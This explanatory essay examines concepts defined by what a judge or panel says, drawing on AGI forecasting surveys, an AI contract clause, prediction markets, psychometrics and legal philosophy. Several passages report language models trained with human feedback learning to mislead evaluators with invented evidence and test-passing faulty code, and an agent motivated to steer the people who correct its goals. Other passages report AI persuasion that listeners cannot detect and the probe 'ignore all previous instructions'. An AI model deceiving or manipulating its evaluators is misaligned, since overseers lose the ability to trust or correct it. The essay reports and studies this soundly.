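Its chance of success is 52% if it needs to pass only one of three trials, but 1% if it must pass all three. The committee would have to choose between these rules, and two of its members represent the two sides of the bet.

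The rules define a human as someone of the kind that existed in 2001, without enhancement by machine intelligence. Judges must be human in this sense, so they presumably couldn't ask a chatbot for help. But most judges in 2029 will have talked to chatbots for years, so they won't have the expectations people had in 2001. The rules can change if they turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence. In 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed a Turing test, Kurzweil looked at a transcript and didn't claim the money. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters have put the chance of a pass under the bet's rules at 85% (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

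### Asking a panel what it will say later

Other forecasters predict the answer of a panel they belong to. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, it asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It also asked what year this would happen, if it did.

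The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

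The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's heading over these results gives a median forecast of AGI by 2050 but leaves out the panel and the condition. The condition makes a difference of several years. Someone who held the experts' median views would give a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4) and would reach 50% in about 2057, interpolating between the published figures. A footnote to the same post describes AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. A panelist using that description could give a different year without disagreeing with anyone about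 AI.

### The two questions inside a forecast

Suppose Ben, who earlier tried to predict Ana's answers, has to forecast whether such a panel will say in 2050 that AGI exists. He first has to ask himself whether it will exist, and then what the panel will say in either case. Suppose he gives AGI a 0.4 chance of existing by then. If it exists, he thinks the panel will say yes with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, he thinks they will mistakenly say yes with probability 0.1. His forecast of a yes is therefore

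0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42.

This is close to 0.4 only because the panel's errors nearly cancel out. Its mistaken yeses add 0.06 and its mistaken noes subtract 0.04. If Ben thought AGI had only a 0.05 chance of existing, the same panel would give him a forecast of 0.14, nearly three times as high. Most of that 0.14 would come from cases where the panel mistakenly said yes.

We also can't infer Ben's view of AI from his forecast of 0.42. He would give the same forecast if he were certain that AGI wouldn't exist but thought there was a 42% chance that the panel would be fooled into saying it did.

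An earlier survey by the institute shows how easily people confuse these questions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, discusses a question about whether AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had been asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her forecast that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 36%.

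The expected share of panelists who will choose an answer is different from the probability that most of them will choose it. Suppose Ben is certain that exactly 40% of the panel will choose "rapid". He should answer 40% if asked for the share, but 0% if asked for the probability that more than half will choose it. At least one respondent, himself a superforecaster, admitted that he had misread the question. The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. Respondents to the 2026 question about AGI give a probability that most panelists will agree, which avoids this confusion, but their answers still combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel.

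These calculations assume that the panel can be wrong about whether AGI exists. If the institute defined "AGI exists" to mean "most panelists say so", Ben would have only one question to answer, and 0.42 would be his probability that AGI exists in that sense. But readers of the survey want to know about AI systems, and would still take the term in its ordinary sense, as the residents did with the council's count of robots.

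### When the judges change

The forecast can also move when nothing changes in the world except the judges. Suppose that after years of using chatbots the panel becomes easier to satisfy, and will say yes with probability 0.4 even if no system meets the definition. Ben's probability that AGI exists is still 0.4, but his forecast of a yes rises to

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60.

If readers assume the panel is as strict as before, they will conclude that Ben has become more optimistic about AI. Under the old standards, he would have forecast 0.60 only if he thought AGI had a 0.625 chance. If the panel instead became stricter, saying yes with probability 0.5 when AGI existed and 0.02 when it didn't, his forecast would fall to 0.21.

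The institute's definition prevents some of this by comparing AI systems with professionals as they were in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs. But the definition can't fix how strictly panelists apply it. If a system beats the professionals in every occupation except one obscure branch of insurance, some panelists will say that AGI exists and others will say that it doesn't, because the definition requires every occupation. The panel in 2050 will also almost certainly have different members.

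In the Turing test, the judges' expectations affect the result. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". If everyone learned to do this, the same program would probably pass less often. Jones and Bergen accept that a machine's success depends on people's changing ideas of humans and machines. A pass in 2025 therefore depends on both GPT-4.5 and the people who judged it that year, and a fall in the pass rate by 2029 wouldn't show that AI systems had become worse.

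### A panel in a contract

Until recently, a good deal of money depended on what a panel would say about AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft, its largest commercial partner. Any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI would "be verified by an independent expert panel", and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The announcement does not name the panel's members, define AGI or give a voting rule.

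The payments would have stopped if the panel said yes, even if it was wrong. For the payments, then, the panel's answer would have worked as a stipulation, although the word "verified" suggests a measurement. The panel also couldn't act until OpenAI declared AGI, so to forecast the end of the payments, one would have multiplied the probability of that declaration by the probability that the panel would then agree. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare early, which is presumably why Microsoft wanted somebody else to check.

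An earlier version of the agreement reportedly used profit as the test instead. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a 2024 press report that AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Accountants can check a profit more easily than experts can recognise general intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a very good chatbot that nobody would call AGI.

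The clause no longer seems to be in force. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and runs through 2032. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read this as the end of the AGI clause, which is very plausible for the payments and the exclusive rights. Microsoft's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so it is unclear what happened to the rule for research methods. The payments now depend on a date and a cap instead of a panel's verdict, and Microsoft gave greater predictability as one benefit of the new terms.

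### Prediction markets

On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so somebody has to decide whether it did. The site Polymarket ran a market on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Under its rules, "yes" would pay out if photographs or video showed the Ukrainian president in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The result was to be based on a consensus of credible reporting. If traders disputed it, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA would vote, and those who had committed more tokens would get more votes.

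Zelenskyy then came to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and button-up shirt, 404 Media reported. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* contrasts the token holders' refusal to call this a suit with coverage by the BBC, the New York Post and Reuters. In two votes on proposals from June, token holders cast more than 90% of the voting power for "no suit yet". In the final vote, 93.25% went to "no suit" and 5.44% to "yes", according to the Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market settled on "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

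Photographs showed what Zelenskyy had worn, so hardly anyone was uncertain about that. The dispute was about whether those clothes counted as a suit and who was entitled to decide. By July, a trader who wanted to make money had to predict how UMA's voters would rule, and her own view of the jacket mattered only as evidence of theirs. The voters' earlier ruling on a similar outfit was probably better evidence. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that they had decided in May that it wasn't a suit. Their July verdict was at least consistent with that.

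Angry traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. Craig, a journalist at DL News, quotes a defence that UMA voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules and protect the system's long-run health. Neither claim is easy to check from the result, because a 93% share of tokens could come from thousands of people who agree about suits or from a few rich ones.

On another site, Manifold, the person who writes a question usually decides the answer. *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold* gives the example "Will I enjoy moving to Miami". The author can judge this unusually well because it is about her own enjoyment, and no newspaper will report the answer. The blogger Zvi warns traders in *Zvi’s Manifold Markets House Rules* that his judgement is final on his own subjective questions, and tells them, "Know your judge." Authors may also trade in the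 markets they will settle. Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, recalls that nearly everybody the founders told about this thought it was crazy at first. Traders have to rely largely on the author's reputation, although Manifold has guidance on when others may settle a question whose author has stopped using the site.

### Whether a settled question is worth it

Precise criteria that leave no role for a judge can also miss the point of a question. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on the site Kalshi about the forgiveness of American student debt. The government announced debt relief, but the rules counted it only if it came by executive order or law, and it did not. Traders who had correctly predicted the relief lost their money. A sensible judge would have noticed the problem, but she might have had her own views about what counts as forgiveness.

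Researchers who study forecasts of existential risk face the same choice. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends mixing questions that are easy to settle but may be barely relevant with the most relevant ones, which may be hard to settle. A question about a panel's future opinion is an attempt to be both relevant and easy to settle, since it concerns something people care about, such as AGI, and can be settled by counting votes.

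The main advantage of such questions, and the institute's reason for asking them, is that researchers can score the forecasts. If forecasters only had to say whether progress would be rapid, people in 2030 might still disagree about who had been right. The institute's Ezra Karger gives another reason, using the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own opinion isn't very informative, but he may still predict his colleagues' answers well, and a researcher can reward him for accuracy.

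The drawback is that a good score may reflect knowledge of the panel rather than of AI. titotal points out that two people can both give "rapid" a 50% chance of winning the vote, one because she thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel to recognise it, the other because he thinks the panel answers at random. Both get the same score. This may not matter for a contract, since a company that wants to know when its payments will stop needs to predict the panel. It matters much more to a government that wants to know how soon to prepare for AGI.

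titotal's remedy is to ask each person for her own probability as well as her forecast of the panel, and to ask what she thinks the panel would say if progress really were rapid. Applied to Ben, the three answers would be 0.4, 0.42 and 0.9, from which it follows that he puts the chance of a mistaken yes at 0.1. If his forecast rose to 0.60 a year later, the other two answers would help show whether he had changed his mind about AI or about the panel. The institute could score him on what the panel did, but it would have to take the 0.4 on trust.

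## How consistent are real judges, and how easily are they influenced?

A contract can make a payment depend on whatever a panel says, but a definition of "trying" is of little use if the judge gives a different answer next week, or gives the answer the robot's manufacturer has talked her into. Psychologists assess any such procedure for reliability, which is how consistently it gives the same answer when the thing being measured hasn't changed, and validity, which is how well the answer measures what it is supposed to measure.

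Suppose Ana says yes to every film in which the robot has painted eyes, and no to all the others. A researcher who tests her twice will find her perfectly reliable, even though her answers depend only on the paint and not on the concept she was asked to judge.

### Testing a judge without the right answers

An employer who picks workers with a block-stacking test can later check the test against how well they work, but nobody can check a test of anxiety so directly. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a tester should support her interpretation with a network of laws connecting the supposed trait, which they called a "construct", to other things.

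In their example, test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That alone doesn't show that the test measures anxiety, since the test might measure academic ambition. But suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, then the pattern is good evidence that the test measures anxiety, although no single item in it defines anxiety.

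Cronbach and Meehl treat a human judge as one more test. Suppose a psychologist checks whether counting dots in a drawing exercise reveals "compulsive rigidity" by comparing the counts with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The dots may be just as good a sign as the blotter. If the two methods disagree, the psychiatrist isn't obviously right, because "compulsive rigidity" was never meant to mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". Similarly, people who ask whether a robot was trying to avoid a dog usually aren't asking what impression it made on Ana.

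People can come to trust a test over the human judgement they first used to check it. They first knew temperature by touch, and took an interest in the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. But observers agreed more closely on the thermometer's readings than on how hot things felt, and the readings revealed more regular laws, such as steady melting points. Physicists now trust the thermometer over touch. Similarly, psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called him stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would have looked for whatever was distorting the teachers' judgement.

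Stipulating that the concept means whatever Ana reports rules this out, because it makes her answers valid automatically. If physicists had defined heat by what one person's hand felt, they would have blamed the thermometer for every disagreement and thrown away the better instrument.

The council could still measure Ana's reliability just by asking her again. Since that is the one thing it can measure, it might be tempted to improve it, for example by telling her to say yes whenever the robot's path bends by more than ten degrees. She would then be almost perfectly consistent, but she would be judging angles instead of answering the original question. Cronbach and Meehl also point out that whether stability is a good sign depends on the theory of the trait. If Ana sees the robot's log before she is asked again, changing her answer may count in her favour.

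### One judge, asked again

People are not very consistent judges of probability, even when nothing is hidden from them. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which twenty people repeatedly described in words the probabilities for spinners, which are wheels of chance divided into sectors. They used 111 different phrases for eleven probabilities. The experimenters measured how widely the spinners described by each phrase varied. In about half of the cases, one person's uses of a phrase varied more than the uses of different people did.

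People estimate the size of the sectors on such wheels very accurately, so the variation probably came from how they chose their expressions. The variation was smaller on average for numbers than for phrases, which is a reason to ask Ana for a credence instead of letting her say "quite likely".

A judge can give inconsistent answers without making a mistake. In another experiment, people gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each phrase could mean. The median range was about 0.1 wide for "almost certain" but more than 0.5 wide for "possible". Someone who translates "possible" as 0.3 one day and 0.5 the next may have made an error, or may have picked two points from the same range. Wallsten and Budescu say that the two numbers alone don't show which.

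They also assume, without claiming to prove it, that people hold vague opinions and settle on a precise one only when a task requires it. If so, Ana may think any credence between 0.6 and 0.9 is fair for the robot. She writes 0.8 on Monday and 0.7 on Friday because the card has room for only one number. With a threshold of 0.75, the film counts on Monday but not on Friday, although she hasn't changed her mind. The council could check for this by asking her for a lower and an upper figure.

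The problem is probably worse for "trying", which is vague in the way "tall" is. Wallsten and Budescu think it would be odd for a forecaster to announce a 70% chance that noon will be warm, because the number is more exact than the event it describes. "An 80% chance that the robot was trying" is similarly odd.

### One event, described twice

A judge can give steady answers to each of two questions and still contradict herself between them. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. On their account, the judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

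s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the support for a description, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. Suppose "the robot was trying to avoid the dog" has a support of 6 for Ana and "it was doing something else" has a support of 4. Her credence is 0.6. Now the researcher rewrites the alternative as "it was following a stored route, correcting a skid or doing something else". Nothing has been added logically, but Ana thinks of more ways in which it could be true. If its support rises to 6, her credence falls to 0.5.

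Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. All of them knew that exactly one answer was right. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave an average total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

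In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live for between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live longer than that. These add up to 164%. If we counted every outcome with an average above one half as true, we would conclude both that he would die within ten years and that he would live longer than ten years.

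Each doctor here answered only one question, so none contradicted herself. When 149 medical students judged either the probability that the same man would survive his hospital stay or the probability that he would die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost exactly 100%, as they should. So people don't simply overrate whatever they are asked about. The averages become inconsistent when one possibility is named and several others are lumped together. This affects decisions too. In another case, 32% of students who read five possible diagnoses recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who read only the least alarming one.

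Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found that naming possibilities can lower their judged probability as well as raise it. They told students about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. They asked some students how likely it was that she hated some types of pets, and others how likely it was that she hated "horses or some other types of pets", which is logically the same. Over all their examples, naming an untypical case like this reduced the average from 56.2 to 44.6. Naming a typical case, such as tarantulas, left it at about 57. They suggest that people sometimes average the support for the named cases instead of adding it up. The study had 162 participants but only seven usable examples, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the council could not easily correct for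 an effect that can go in either direction, because it would be hard to predict how a longer card would change Ana's answer.

The doctors' figures also show that we can sometimes catch judges in an error without knowing the truth. Probabilities of 14%, 26%, 55% and 69% add up to 164%, so they can't all be right if only one of the outcomes can happen. Redelmeier and colleagues could also compare the answers with published survival rates, and the average judgement was higher than the published rate for every outcome. The council can check whether Ana's credences about robots add up, but it has no table of how often robots try.

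### Judges who agree, and judges who don't

Judges can agree with each other more closely than with the truth, so their agreement doesn't measure their accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten students with programming experience to judge whether computer programs written by a language model were correct. Each problem came with about 34 tests, so the researchers knew the answers. Verdicts from different students had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with the test results. In a pilot study, the evaluators had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests and avoided difficult inputs, so they would tend to miss the same faults.

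Judges seem especially prone to this kind of agreement when the concept is about agents. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Nearly everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, fought and hid. These viewers would have agreed closely about what the big triangle was trying to do, although only the filmmakers had any aims.

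It may also be unclear how judges interpret a question. When Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people in 2007 to compare the minds of characters such as a baby, a robot and God, the answers fell along two dimensions, the capacity to feel and the capacity to plan and act. People rated the robot as having some capacity to plan and act but very little capacity to feel. If the council asked whether a robot has a mind, Ana might say yes because it plans, and Ben might say no because it can't feel pain.

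People's judgements of language models can also diverge in this way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports persuasion experiments in which some AI systems were made to write messages of about 55 words after a delay of about a minute and a half, instead of nearly 300 words immediately. People rated the slower, briefer systems 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but felt 6.8 points less understood by them. So if "understanding" and "seeming human" were both defined by people's reports, the two definitions could rank the same two systems in opposite orders because of how much the systems wrote and how fast.

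Other disagreements remain after everyone has corrected their mistakes. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence will then convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Similarly, Ana and Ben could still disagree about the robot after both had read its log. Averaging their answers would then be a mistake, because if Ana is certain that the robot was trying and Ben is certain that it wasn't, the mean is 0.5, which neither of them believes.

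### When somebody gains from the answer

Suppose the council now pays the manufacturer £100 for every film that counts as showing a robot trying to avoid an animal. The company could fit a better obstacle sensor, which would change how the robots behave, but it could also paint eyes on them or send a charming engineer to tell Ana how clever they are. The paint and the engineer are ways to cheat if trying is a matter of fact, but if trying is defined as whatever Ana reports, they make more robots try.

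Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out when an AI system would have a reason to do this. He considers an agent that learns what to value by asking people, and whose correct goal depends on their answers. In an example borrowed from a comedy sketch, the agent gives equal weight to two goals, one that rewards baking cakes and one that rewards causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that people will say "cake" if it asks which goal is right.

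If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, with an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If its options were three cakes or one death instead, it would ask, and would give up something else to make sure it got the answer.

This would make no sense if the agent regarded people's answers as evidence about an independent fact. If you know that a trustworthy witness is going to say the butler did it, you should suspect the butler already, and plugging your ears won't make him innocent. Armstrong turns this into a condition. Let C(u) be the claim that u is the correct goal. Then for every action a that the agent could take,

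E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

Under this condition, the agent may expect to learn something, but it can't expect any action to move the probability of a goal in a particular direction. The agent in the example breaks this condition because it knows beforehand that asking would raise the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 1.

Even that condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Left alone, it will make three of the easy thing and expect a score of 1.5. If somebody is going to tell it that the harder goal is the right one, it will make only one and score 1, so it would prefer not to be told. Yet the expected probability of each goal is still one half. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy". He doesn't know how to build such an agent in general,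 and suspects the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

He also proposes compensating the agent whenever its goal changes, by exactly enough that it expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change. The agent then has no reason to steer the answers. But it may also have no reason to protect the process by which people correct it, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

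An agent with a motive to steer a judge would have plenty of methods. Armstrong mentions asking people when they are tired, choosing whom to ask, asking leading questions and carefully selecting examples. The experiments with doctors suggest that some of these would work quite well. An agent that wanted Ana to give a lower credence could list more alternatives on the card.

A trained system can come to exploit its judges even if no one has shown that it plans ahead, as Armstrong's agent does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They usually use an automatic reward that imitates human ratings, because asking people every time would be too slow. Wen and colleagues trained models this way on programming problems and two-choice questions about long passages, then measured how often human evaluators misjudged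 the models' outputs. Evaluators had ten minutes for a program and three for a question, and they were paid more for being right.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators wrong before training | Evaluators wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

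After the model was trained, the evaluators in the first row judged its answers less accurately than chance. Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 percentage points in that row and by 9 and 14 points in the other two, but the models hardly became more accurate. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

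If "correct" had meant "approved by these evaluators", all three models would have counted as improving. We know otherwise only because the programs came with full sets of tests, and because several people had worked out the answers to the reading questions without a time limit. The models were small, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

The evaluators in this experiment may have applied the same standards as before and made more mistakes because the outputs had changed. Persuasion can change the judge's own views. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In the first two studies, AI systems moved people 13.9 points further towards the policy than a chat about a neutral subject did. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major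 international competition moved people 8.3 points further, and 9.7 after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

A shift of 14 points would take Ana's credence from 0.65 to 0.79, past the council's threshold of 0.75. She might be harder to move, since she can look at the film again, while people with views on policy often have nothing so definite to check. But the listeners in these experiments were poor at noticing when they were being misled. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had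 "lied or made things up". So if lying had been defined by what listeners reported, it would have had almost nothing to do with whether the claims were true.

### Possible repairs

A larger panel, the usual first suggestion, helps with random variation. Suppose Ana's stated credence varies from day to day with a variance of 0.01, and the typical credences of different judges also have a variance of 0.01. If the council asks ten judges once each, the variance of their mean is 0.02 / 10 = 0.002, a standard deviation of about 0.04. If it asks Ana ten times, and her answers are independent, the variance is 0.01 + 0.01 / 10 = 0.011, a standard deviation of about 0.10. Asking ten judges is therefore much better if the council wants a typical judge's view. If the definition names Ana, however, her difference from other people isn't an error, and asking her ten times gives her own average with a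 standard deviation of about 0.03.

As with the raters in AI debate, neither method removes an error that the judges share. The 164% came from averaging the answers of 52 physicians. A large panel is harder to bribe, but one AI system can talk to every member at once. Choosing a varied panel may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was significantly more persuasive than people in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners they examined.

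Training can correct ignorance and carelessness, but whether it makes the judges more valid depends on what they learn. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching for intelligence tests, which is harmless if it improves pupils' thinking at school as well as their scores, but makes the test less valid if it improves only the scores. Similarly, teaching Ana how obstacle sensors work should help her judge robots she hasn't seen before. Drilling her until she agrees with the other judges will improve the council's reliability figures, but may not make its judgments any more valid.

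Fixing the questions prevents anyone from shifting the answer by changing the words, but it also makes the bias of the chosen wording permanent. If every doctor had received the short list, their estimates for gastroenteritis would have looked consistent at around 31%, and nobody would have discovered that naming three more diseases could halve them. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, instead of comparing one specific possibility with "everything else". *Support Theory* also reports that the sums are less inflated when people judge frequencies. The council could therefore ask how many out of a hundred robots behaving like this would be trying to avoid the dog. It should try several wordings before it fixes one, and publish how much the estimates varied between them.

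More time helps a rushed judge. Wen's evaluators had three minutes for a passage that other readers could study without a limit, and this surely caused some of their mistakes. But more time doesn't fully protect a judge. The reward in the first row of the table came from people who had judged similar answers without a time limit, and it produced the largest rise in errors for the passages.

A long break from the persuader may help more than a few extra minutes with him. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the council suspects that somebody has tried to influence Ana, it could ask her again next year, which would remove most of the influence. But the council has to publish its number this year.

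The most direct protection is to collect Ana's reports before anybody has a reason to influence her. If she judged two hundred films in January and the council announced the payments in February, the charming engineer can no longer change those judgments. But this protects only her answers about those films, and it also preserves her mistakes, including those she would have corrected after reading the logs.

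It also doesn't stop the company from adapting its robots to her. In Wen's experiments with passages, people gave the ratings used for the rewards before training began, so the models had no chance to persuade them. The models only had to learn what such people approve of. Similarly, a manufacturer that studied Ana's January reports would soon find out about the painted eyes.

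## What is the judge supposed to go by?

Suppose that under the council's rules, a robot tries to avoid an animal if and only if Ana says so. Before she watches the first film of the year, she reads the rule to find out what to look for. Under the rule, the film counts if she says yes and doesn't count if she says no. Either answer would fit, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer one.

Ana could try to predict her own answer, but she hasn't made up her mind. The obvious way to do so is to look at the robot and ask herself whether it was trying, and "trying" is the word the rule was meant to define. Other people don't have this problem, because the clerk who compiles the count can read Ana's answer sheet, and Ben can forecast her answer from her earlier ones.

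### Law as a prediction

Legal philosophers have argued about a definition of this kind for more than a century. In *The Path of the Law*, Oliver Wendell Holmes (1897) defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He suggested looking at the law as a bad man would in order to see it clearly. This man doesn't share his neighbours' concern for morals but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so it doesn't matter to him whether the state calls a payment a fine or a tax. If he signs a contract, his duty to keep it is only a prediction that a court will make him pay damages if he doesn't.

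This explains some cases well, such as Holmes's example of a written contract to give a lecture that mentions no date. One party thinks it means within a week, and the other thinks it means whenever he is ready. The court says it means within a reasonable time, and this binds them both although neither had it in mind. A lawyer advising either party needs to know what the court will say, and finding out what her client meant won't help her much.

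Holmes was describing the law from the point of view of a lawyer's client, and he acknowledged there were wider ones. But he was a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts at the time. If he had wondered what the law was in a case before him, he would have had to predict, under his definition, what the courts of Massachusetts would decide, including his own part in the decision.

Holmes thought that the logic of a judge's decision rests on a judgement, often an unconscious one, about which of several competing aims matters more. For example, the law protects someone who in good faith gives false information about a servant, because people have thought it more important that such information flow freely than that the harm be prevented. This is a plausible account of a judge's reasons, but those reasons aren't predictions of what a court will do.

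### The scorer's discretion

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered theories like Holmes's in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He accepted that private people and their advisers often do best to predict the courts, especially where the rules are unclear. But he denied that a court's own statement of the law could be a prediction. He argued that the judge is either doing as she likes and presenting it as law, or applying a rule she regards as the standard for a correct decision.

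Hart thought that judges mostly do the second, and that our predictions of them usually depend on it. We can predict that a chess player will move her bishop diagonally because we know she accepts the rule about bishops, but she isn't predicting her own behavior when she moves it. He also pointed out that people who understood decisions and predictions but had no rules couldn't tell a court's decision from anybody else's. Likewise, the council adopted a rule that Ana is the judge, and no forecast of her answers could replace that rule.

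His main example is a game whose players at first keep their own score, applying the scoring rule as best they can and mostly agreeing. They then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense the score is now whatever she says, but the scoring rule hasn't changed, and her job is to apply it. If she is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but she has still made a mistake.

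Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. The scorer's rulings are final in this game too, but they can't be right or wrong.

The players' statements also mean different things in the two games. In the ordinary game, a player who says "that makes 43" is applying the scoring rule himself, though without any authority. If the scorer writes 42, the player's statement doesn't change the result, but it would be absurd to call it a failed prediction. In scorer's discretion, the same statement could only be a prediction of what the scorer will write. So if Ana is an ordinary scorer, Ben can disagree with her about the robot, but if the council is playing scorer's discretion, he can only predict her judgment.

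Hart concludes that a verdict can be final without being infallible. Ronald Dworkin, one of his best-known critics, similarly distinguished two kinds of discretion, as Shiner (2011) explains in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*. You have one kind when nobody can reverse your decision, and the other when no standard set by the relevant authority binds you. Suppose a lieutenant tells a sergeant either to take his five most experienced men on patrol or to pick any five he likes. If the patrol leaves before anyone can check, the sergeant's choice is final under both orders, but he could have picked the wrong men only under the first.

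Hart thought that rules leave some cases open. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but the people who wrote it may never have thought about an electric toy car. Whoever applies the rule then has to choose, by asking whether the toy is enough like the clear cases in the ways that matter. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* discusses a 1956 paper in which Hart placed discretion between choosing arbitrarily and applying a definite rule. Ana would need discretion to judge the robot that shifts its path by two centimetres. Nothing settles her answer in advance, but she can compare the robot with clearer cases on either side.

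American judges sometimes claim less freedom than this. *Calling Balls and Strikes (2026)* discusses Chief Justice John Roberts's remark that judges should be like baseball umpires, which presents the judge as only reporting what the law already is. Hart's judge can do that in clear cases but has to do more in the others.

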